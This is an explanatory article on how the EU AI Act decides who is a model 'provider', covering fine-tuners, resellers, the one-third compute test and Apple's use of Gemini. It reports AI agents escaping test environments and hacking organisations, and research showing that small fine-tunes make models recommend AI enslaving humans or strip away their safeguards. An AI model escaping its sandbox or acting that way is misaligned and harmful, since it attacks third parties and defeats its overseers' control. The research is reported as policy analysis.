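# Substance over form in deciding who counts as an AI model provider

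## The AI supply chain and what depends on being the provider

Substance over form is the legal principle that a court or authority should judge an arrangement by what the parties do, whatever their documents call it. Tax authorities use it against transactions that exist mainly on paper, and employment courts use it when a contract describes a worker as self-employed. The same problem comes up in AI regulation over the word "provider". The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on the provider of an AI model or product. The European Commission summarises the definition of a model's provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

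Several firms usually handle an AI product between the first training run and the user. Each can choose, within limits, how to arrange its contracts, technology and corporate structure, and some of those choices affect who counts as the provider.

### Five companies in one chain

Five invented companies stand for the main positions in the chain. Each name starts with the same letter as the company's role.

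- **Basalt** is the base developer. It trains a large language model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training). It sells access over an API, a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It also licenses copies of the weights, the numbers that training produces, to a few customers.
- **Fennel** is the fine-tuner. It licenses a copy of Basalt's weights, trains the model further on judgments and contracts, and sells the result as a legal model.
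- **Willow** is the wrapper. Its writing assistant adds instructions to whatever the user types, sends the text to Basalt's API and displays the answer. Willow trains nothing.
- **Indigo** is the integrator. It builds Basalt's model into a recruiting tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work.
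- **Russet** is the reseller, a telephone company that offers Basalt's model to its customers as "Russet AI". It changes the name and the logo and leaves the rest alone.

Only Basalt has the original training data and the test results. Fennel knows what it added, but most of what Willow, Indigo and Russet know about the model comes from Basalt. Basalt can therefore meet a duty to document or test the model much more easily than a company further along the chain can. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, similarly describes "a degree of legal fiction" in treating a user as the provider of a high-risk system, because many of the duties presuppose knowledge or control that the user may not have. So a company further along the chain can have an honest reason for not wanting the role, apart from the expense.

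### Models and systems

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. On its own it has no user interface, user accounts or fixed purpose. An AI system is a usable product built around one or more models. Basalt's weights are a model, while Willow's assistant and Indigo's recruiting tool are systems. If Basalt also runs its own chatbot, it is the provider of both a model and a system. The scope clause in Article 2 therefore lists both providers of systems and providers of general-purpose models, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

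To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission looks first at training compute. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission, models with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset typically use about that much compute. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be general enough.

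The separate rules for models came late. The first drafts regulated AI by its use, and critics objected that this did not account for GPT-type generative models, which have no particular use until someone builds them into an application. Slaughter and May recall that the model rules nearly derailed the law because of fears that they would harm European developers such as Mistral.

The Commission gives three reasons for attaching duties to the model itself. Companies that build systems on a model cannot meet their own obligations without knowing what it can and cannot do. The training data may include copyright-protected work. And the most capable models may carry risks for the Union market as a whole. All three seem to us sound reasons for regulating Basalt, but they are weaker reasons for regulating Russet, which has no training data to summarise and no training process to describe.

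The division between models and systems also produces some odd results. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates text must mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as AI-generated, but the provider of the underlying model has no such duty. The more advanced methods for marking plain text work by influencing the model's choice of words. Willow has the duty but cannot use these methods without help from Basalt, which controls the model. Slaughter and May report that system providers are already pressing model providers for such help.

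### What provider status costs

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it current. According to the Commission, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it. The provider must give a second set of documents to companies that build on the model, without waiting for a request. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have reserved their rights, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

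Open-source developers have fewer obligations. Someone who releases a model under a free licence, makes the weights and architecture public and does not monetise it doesn't have to prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

Basalt could not use that exemption even if it gave its model away, because it trained the model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and so carries systemic risk. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the provider proves otherwise. Basalt must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute. The Commission then decides, and it can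 also designate models below the threshold.

For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay;
- protecting both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

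Providers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Under the code's terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties of a system's provider depend on what the system is used for. If the Act lists that use as high-risk, the provider has to run a risk management process, write technical documentation, keep event logs and make human oversight possible. Before the system goes on the market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Slaughter and May note that the provider can often carry out this check internally.

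Recruitment is on the list, but not every recruiting product is covered. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives examples from the Commission's draft guidance. A tool that filters and ranks candidates, as Indigo's does, is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. Checking job adverts for discriminatory wording does not make a tool high-risk. A tool that writes job descriptions may avoid that classification if a human has specified the qualifications, but is high-risk if it generates them itself. All of these tools could run on the same model from Basalt.

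Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. If Fennel turns over €20 million a year, it could in theory be fined three quarters of its annual revenue. We would not expect a fine near that level for a small firm's first offence, but Fennel would still have reason to take the risk seriously. Article 99 sets the same two figures for providers of high-risk systems, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower one.

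When a company escapes a duty, what happens to that duty depends on the company's place in the chain. If Russet is not the provider, Basalt still is, and the documentation exists. If Fennel is not the provider, Basalt's file still describes the original model, but nobody has to document what Fennel changed. If nobody is the provider of Indigo's tool, employers rank applicants with a system that nobody has assessed. The last case seems the most serious to us.

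### The dates as they now stand

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules for AI models kept their original timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models released from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers; most transparency duties for systems |
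| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidance before they could comply. In September 2026, Slaughter and May found the standards "still nowhere to be seen".

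The postponement gives Indigo a reason to launch before December 2027 and then to describe every later change as minor. According to Mayer Brown, a high-risk system already in service before the new dates falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on talks with companies. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office says it will continue these technical dialogues and use its formal powers where they fall short. Those powers include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people.

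The Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had asked some leading developers about security and risk mitigation. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

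The Commission then turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of testing environments and hacked other organisations during the summer. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

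Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. In the same report, however, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

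Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can plausibly deny being a provider, since both train models and sell them under their own names. The public record of enforcement therefore gives little indication of how the Commission would treat Fennel or Russet. The question of who is the provider would come up early in such a case, because the power to demand documents applies to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A company that denies being the provider can dispute the request itself, before anyone considers whether it complied.

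National authorities are mostly responsible for high-risk systems, and they are behind schedule. Only eight member states had notified their single contact points by March 2026, against a deadline of August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Form, substance, avoidance, evasion and arbitrage

The form of an arrangement is what the documents call it, and its substance is what the parties do and who controls it. Suppose a father "sells" his car to his daughter for one euro. The arrangement is a sale in form, because the paper has a price and two signatures, but in substance it is a gift.

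Avoidance means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. On a street with a two-hour parking limit meant to free up spaces for shoppers, a driver who moves the car one space along every two hours is avoiding the limit. Evasion means breaking the rule, usually by concealment, as when the driver leaves the car where it is and secretly turns the parking disc forward.

Regulatory arbitrage is a term from finance and tax. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), uses it for exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal or regulatory treatment. For example, if a country taxes sandwiches eaten in a café more heavily than takeaway ones, the owner can sell every sandwich "to go" and put benches outside. Customers still eat in nearly the same place, but the owner pays less tax.

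Avoidance is harder to tell from ordinary business in the AI supply chain than in the parking case. Willow does no training because a writing assistant does not need any, and nobody would call that avoidance. Fennel is less clear. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Fennel stops just short of that threshold because the model is good enough, that is ordinary business. If it stops only to stay below the threshold, some would call it avoidance and others would say that thresholds exist to let companies do this. Understating the compute in its records would be evasion, and hard to catch at present. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to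 verify claims about compute.

The drafters did foresee one way to avoid the Act, in which a European company sends its data to an AI system abroad and takes back only the results, so that the system is never on the EU market. Recital 22 gives this as a reason why the Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the Union. Slaughter and May point out that even one AI-generated picture, made in India and shared on social media in Europe, might bring the original provider under the Act.

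## The legal test for a model provider

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines a provider by who "develops" a model or has it "developed", who "places it on the market", and whose "name or trademark" it carries, whether or not customers pay.

The Act does not define "develops" or "has developed". The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them (Section 1). In May 2026 the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the edition of 18 July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises a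 preliminary version from April 2025, which differs on several points.

### The elements of the definition

Whether a company develops a model is a question of fact, which an inspector could mostly answer from training logs and cloud bills. Under Section 2.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model starts with the large pre-training run, the long first round of training on broad data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A company can still change whether it counts as the developer by moving its engineers into a subsidiary. If Basalt's researchers work for "Basalt Research" and Basalt only sells the result, Basalt no longer trains anything, even though the same people do the same work.

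The words "has developed" cover that case, because the subsidiary trains the model for its parent. This element depends partly on the facts and partly on how the contract is written, since the contract is the main evidence that one company ordered a model from another. Suppose Russet pays Basalt €10 million for a model tuned to telephone customers' questions. Basalt's engineers would do the same work whether the lawyers wrote a development contract, under which Russet orders a model, or a licence for an existing Basalt model with "customisation services" attached.

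Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The law firm Weil stresses that this need not involve a sale. Whether a model has been placed on the market depends on facts, some of which the company can choose, such as where it hands over the first copy. If Basalt delivers its model to a customer in Singapore, and the customer brings it to Europe inside a product, Basalt itself has supplied nothing in the EU. The Commission covers this case in Section 3.1.3, under which the model reaches the EU market together with the product, and Basalt is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU.

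The name or trademark is a matter of presentation and the easiest element to change. Basalt could leave its name off the model or release it under someone else's brand, and it would then fall outside the literal definition. In the Commission's examples in Section 3.1.1, however, a company that develops a model and places it on the market is the provider, with no mention of whose name the model carries. This makes relabelling a weak defence against the AI Office. It might work better in court, where a company could argue that the Commission has dropped a condition the legislature wrote into the Act.

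### The Commission's examples

Under Section 3.1.1, a company that has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market is the provider. The developer has the training data and test results but no provider duties for that model. The company that ordered the model therefore needs a contract that gives it access to this information, or it will be unable to write the documentation.

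A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. The repository does not become one, even though it stores the weights and sends a copy to everyone who downloads them.

When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but in some cases it may be the consortium itself. The members can choose their coordinator, and their choice affects the possible fine because the fine depends on turnover. A member with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million as coordinator, whereas a small research institute could face at most €15 million for the same model.

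Section 3.1.2 gives broad examples of placing a model on the market. Offering a model through an API counts, even though customers never receive the weights. So does putting it inside a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store. Basalt therefore could not avoid the model rules by closing its API and selling only a finished chatbot.

In the guidelines' broadest example, a model that never leaves the company still counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to settle claims is therefore a model provider under the guidelines, even though its customers never see the model.

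This example fits the wording of the Act badly. The insurer doesn't supply the model to anyone, and an internal tool has little need for a trademark. The Commission relies on recital 97, but recitals only explain a law and are not binding by themselves. If a company challenges the guidelines in court, this seems one of the points where it would be more likely to win. Still, there is a good practical reason for the example. Without it, the insurer could avoid the model rules by keeping the model to itself, even if it used the model to decide thousands of claims a day.

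### Control over the weights

When two companies take part in fine-tuning, it can be unclear which of them modified the model. Fennel's case is simple because Fennel has a licensed copy of Basalt's weights and does the training itself. But many developers also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, where the customer uploads examples through the API and the developer's computers adjust the weights. The customer can then send requests to the new version, but usually doesn't get a copy of the weights.

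In a footnote to Section 3.2, the European Commission says that determining whether the original provider or the other company modifies the model requires a case-by-case assessment, and that an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights". The Commission does not define control. It could sensibly be read as the ability to copy or delete the weights, train them further, and decide who may use them.

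Suppose Fennel gives up its licensed copy and switches to Basalt's hosted service, with the same training data and compute. Lawyers who use the product would notice no difference, but on this reading, Basalt would probably now be the company that modifies the model. The legal version would be a further stage of Basalt's own model, and Fennel would not have to ask whether it had used enough compute to become a provider. Basalt would have to keep its documentation current for a version trained on Fennel's data, even though Basalt may have promised not to look at that data.

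Control is a matter of fact, so Fennel cannot change it just by rewording a contract. A clause saying that Fennel "owns" the tuned model should count for little if only Basalt can open the files. But moving the files would change who has control, and that is not difficult. Control of the weights is also a poor guide to who shaped the model. In the hosted case, Fennel chose every example and decided what the model should learn, while Basalt supplied computers and a standard procedure.

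The AI Office could take this into account, since the footnote makes control one factor among others. In a later FAQ, which CADE Project summarises, the Office links the shift of duties both to how far a company modifies the model and to its operational control over the result.

Renting computers is different from buying a fine-tuning service. If Fennel trains its licensed copy on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company owns the hardware, but Fennel decides what happens to the weights, so Fennel is the one modifying the model. The repository example supports this reading, because there too a company stores the weights without becoming the provider.

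### Basalt, Willow and Russet

Basalt meets every element of the definition. It pre-trained the model and offers it in the EU through its API, under its own name.

Willow does not develop the model. It also does not have the model developed, because Basalt built it for customers in general and would have built it without Willow. Putting its brand on the writing assistant does not make Willow the model's provider, because a company's brand only matters if the company developed the product in question or had it developed. Willow developed the assistant, so it is the provider of a system.

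Under Section 3.1.3, the company that developed a model and first made it available to others is responsible for it. The Commission's chatbot example doesn't change this. Launching a chatbot can place the model inside it on the market, but the example concerns when a model reaches the market, not who is responsible for it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, reaches the same result for a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own brand. That company provides only the system, even after modest fine-tuning, and the original provider keeps the duties for the model.

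Russet is harder to classify because it supplies the name but did not develop the model. In the simplest case, Basalt has already released the model in Europe. Only the first release counts as placing on the market, so Russet's later offer does not count, and Basalt is the provider. The Act can make a company the provider of a high-risk system because it puts its name on someone else's product, but it has no such rule for models.

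Suppose Basalt makes a model that only Russet may sell. If Basalt developed it on Russet's behalf, Russet is the provider under Section 3.1.1. But Basalt has also developed a model and made it available to a company further along the chain, which makes Basalt the provider under Section 3.1.3. The guidelines do not explain how to choose between these answers. The answer seems to depend on the words "on its behalf", which the two companies can include in their contract or leave out.

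It would be better to look at how Russet and Basalt divided the work. If Russet specified the model, paid for the training and received the weights, it is reasonable to say that Russet had the model developed. If Russet only chose a tone of voice and a logo, Basalt sold it a variant of an existing product.

Basalt might also supply the special model without a name and argue that it never placed anything on the market under its own name. Russet would argue that it developed nothing. If a court accepted both arguments, the model would have no provider. The Commission's reading prevents this, and a court would probably look for a way to prevent it too. Basalt is the more sensible choice of provider, since it can document the training and Russet cannot.

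### Apple's models and Google's Gemini

Apple sells models under its own brand that depend in some way on Google's. In a joint statement of 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026), the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next generation of "Apple Foundation Models" would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would help power new features, including a more personal Siri voice assistant. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its privacy-protected server system. Apple declined to comment on the terms, as Daring Fireball (2026) noted, and Google referred CNBC to the statement.

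In June, Apple presented five models that its technical account describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". All five started from a shared foundation and were then specialised. Apple pre-trained them on cloud TPUs, a type of chip that Google designs, and the most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The technical account does not mention Gemini, although Apple's press release does, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple's WWDC Announcement of the New Apple Intelligence System* (2026).

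Apple's executives have emphasised the distance between its models and Google's products. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", software chief Craig Federighi said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. AppleInsider reports that Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then refined them with distillation from Gemini. For the fifth and most capable model, it describes only the servers.

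Others describe the same arrangement differently. The software developer Willison (2026) writes that Apple is licensing "a custom Gemini-derived model". In *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Chan (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called the new Siri "powered by Google".

None of these statements gives the price, or reveals whether Google handed over Gemini's weights or only its outputs. They also leave open how much of the work on the shared foundation was Google's, how much compute each company contributed, and who controls the finished weights. The answer under Article 3(3) depends on these facts:

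- If Apple trained the models and used Gemini only as a teacher, Apple developed them and is the provider.
- If Google trained them to Apple's order, Apple had them developed. It is again the provider, provided that Google worked on its behalf.
- If Google handed over a finished version of Gemini and Apple trained it further, Apple is a fine-tuner. Below the compute threshold for fine-tuners, Google would remain the provider of a model that the public knows as Apple's.

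Apple's own account fits the first possibility best, but distillation is a difficult case. In Section 2.2, the European Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Apple also has a commercial reason to insist that the models are its own, because it promises its customers privacy. The more firmly it insists on this, the harder it will be for Apple to deny that it is the provider.

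Apple might still argue that it has not placed the models on the EU market. It has withheld the new Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and was still doing so on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*. But Apple also gives smaller app developers free access to the models on its servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). If a developer releases an app in the EU that uses these models, they have reached the EU market even if the new Siri has not.

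The public record does not show whether Apple accepts the role of model provider. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, covers the training summaries that model providers must publish. In December 2026, Apple was not on the tracker's list of companies with a summary or on its preliminary list of companies that owe one. Microsoft has published a summary for MAI-DS-R1, even though it made that model by further training one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

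### Where the model ends

The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", although the second definition depends on that term. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, argue that this gap leaves the duties of companies in the supply chain uncertain, because it is often unclear whether a change affects the model or only the system around it. They screened 896 academic papers and kept 37, and they reviewed more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. Most of the definitions in laws and standards are based on the OECD's work and repeat its ambiguities.

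Fennel could take advantage of this uncertainty. Instead of training the model on judgments, it could store them in a database, search them for each question and add the relevant passages to the request. Lawyers would get a broadly similar product, but Fennel could argue that it had only built a system. If it trained the model instead, it would have to consider whether it had become a model provider.

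Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under that definition, Fennel's database and Willow's added instructions are part of the system. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods produce, would seem to be part of the model. Inspectors could apply this definition fairly easily, because they would only need to check whether a company had changed or added any trained parameters. However, Fennel could still choose the database to avoid counting as a model provider.

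Companies have already used the boundary as a defence. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company whose system drew on as many as three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. It could keep operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes differed mainly because privacy laws did. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that their additions had led the model to produce the material.

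The missing definition matters most for companies like Fennel, which can reach a similar result by changing either the model or the system. It matters much less for Basalt and Willow, which fall on opposite sides of any plausible line. A better definition would not settle the cases of Russet or Apple, where the main doubt is who developed the model or had it developed.

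## The one-third compute test for fine-tuners

Fennel trains Basalt's weights further, so it cannot argue that it has only built a system around someone else's model. But further training alone does not make it a provider. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, modifying a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act sets no threshold for how large the modification must be. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in Section 3.2 of its guidelines, which covers "downstream modifiers", companies that change a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf.

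### The legal standard and the indicator

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if it has made a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small company would struggle to apply this legal standard, so the Commission adds an indicator that needs only arithmetic: whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

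The one-third line is only an indicator of whether a modification is significant, so it can give the wrong result. Fennel might stay far below the line and still change the model significantly, or use a great deal of compute and change very little. The law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and notes that factors other than compute could also show a significant change.

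In its later FAQ, the European Commission treats the one-third indicator almost as the rule itself. It writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as modifications above one third. In Section 2.1 of the guidelines, on what makes a model general-purpose, the Commission says expressly that an exceptional model can fall on the other side of the compute threshold, but Section 3.2 has no such sentence about modifications. A fine-tuner that stays below one third can therefore reasonably say that the Commission told it that it would not count as a provider, although neither text binds the Court of Justice.

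### Why the threshold is relative

For large language models of the common "dense" type, the guidelines give an approximate formula for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model reads during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

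If Fennel trains the same model on D′ further tokens, it uses about 6 × P × D′. Dividing this by the original compute cancels the six and the number of parameters, leaving D′/D. For ordinary fine-tuning, the modifier therefore exceeds the one-third threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would catch modifiers of large models sooner. The relative threshold corrects for model size, but it is harder to reach for models that were originally trained on more data. The annex to the guidelines lists a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A company that added 5 trillion tokens to the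 larger model would cross its threshold of 4 trillion. If it added the same data to the smaller model, it would stay well below that model's threshold of 12 trillion, even though a smaller model can probably absorb less new data without losing what it already knows.

The Commission also gives three reasons for expecting modifications above the one-third threshold to matter. Authorities and downstream companies may need to know about changes of that size. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. And if the original model has systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change it.

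### What a fine-tuner above the line has to do

Following recital 109, the Commission requires a modifier that becomes a provider to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and training summary likewise need to cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier from outside the EU also needs a representative there. These duties seem manageable for a company that has just paid for such a large training run, since it should have most of the information in its records.

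If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. Fennel would go from having no model duties at 33% of Basalt's compute to having the heaviest ones in the Act at 34%. It is hard to see how a company could evaluate only the modification, because testers can only test the resulting model.

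### A worked example

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which corresponds to 5 trillion tokens of further training.

The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The estimates use the chip's peak speed and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples.

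| | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 100% | about 400,000 |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33% | about 135,000 |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 0.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 4.6% | about 19,000 |
| Fine-tune on 300 million tokens | 0.3 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.002% | about 8 |

Three hundred million tokens is equivalent to a few thousand books. A company could train the model on all of that text in a working day with one chip, but it would have to do almost 17,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold.

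Fennel is even less likely to reach the one-third threshold, because Basalt used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 10^25, or about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip costs €2 an hour to rent, Fennel would have to spend about €11 million of its €20 million turnover on a single training run.

For companies near the one-third threshold, the result also depends on how accurately the original developer and the modifier estimate their training compute. The guidelines allow each estimate to be off by up to 30% in either direction, so a reported ratio of exactly one third could reflect a true ratio anywhere from 18% to 62%.

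### When the original compute is unknown

Fennel can count the parameters in its copy of Basalt's weights, but it can't see how many tokens Basalt used, and Basalt doesn't have to tell it. The European Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computing resources in the file for the authorities, but not in the documents for companies that build on the model.

The guidelines therefore include a fallback for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The modifier compares its own compute with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion. For Fennel, the threshold falls from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that much compute would still cost nearly €4 million at the same rental price.

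A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original developer used is normally held to a lower threshold, because the fallback assumes the minimum that would put the model in its category. The true figure is usually higher, so a third of it would be a higher threshold. A modifier near the threshold therefore has a reason to ask for the figure, and an original developer that wants its customers to stay below the threshold has a reason to supply it.

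This doesn't work for a model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk even though its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the Commission designates a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider once it uses 10^24 FLOP, but one that doesn't know can use 3.3 × 10^24 without becoming a provider, so modifiers have an incentive not to find out. The same happens on a smaller scale with a model that counts as general-purpose even though its training took less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission could fix both cases by publishing the compute of designated models, or by setting the fallback at a third of the lowest plausible estimate for the model in question.

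### Small fine-tunes with large effects

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Compute is an even weaker guide to how a model behaves, because behavior can change after very little training.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended AI enslave humans and others that gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers saw a weaker effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from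 Alibaba.

One comparison model learned from secure code, and another learned from the same kind of insecure code after the user had explained that it was for a security class. Neither showed much of the effect. These runs used about as much compute as the harmful one, so no compute threshold, however low, could separate them from it.

Even if every example were 1,000 tokens long, the training set would contain only 6 million tokens. For the model in the table, training on them would take 0.00004% of the original compute, and the one-third threshold is more than 800,000 times higher.

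Other researchers have since reproduced the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. It reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the effect in further models and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. The change therefore takes little compute to cause and, provided that someone notices it, little to undo.

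Companies can also remove safeguards on purpose. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. According to the report, the US standards institute NIST considers that model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 buys about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the lower of the two fallback thresholds.

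The importance of this for the one-third test depends on what the fine-tuner would have to do as a provider. If the original model has no systemic risk, a company that trained it on insecure code would have to describe its 6,000 examples, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary. Article 53 would not require it to ask the eight questions. Under a lower threshold, the company would have had to produce more documents but might well still not have discovered the problem.

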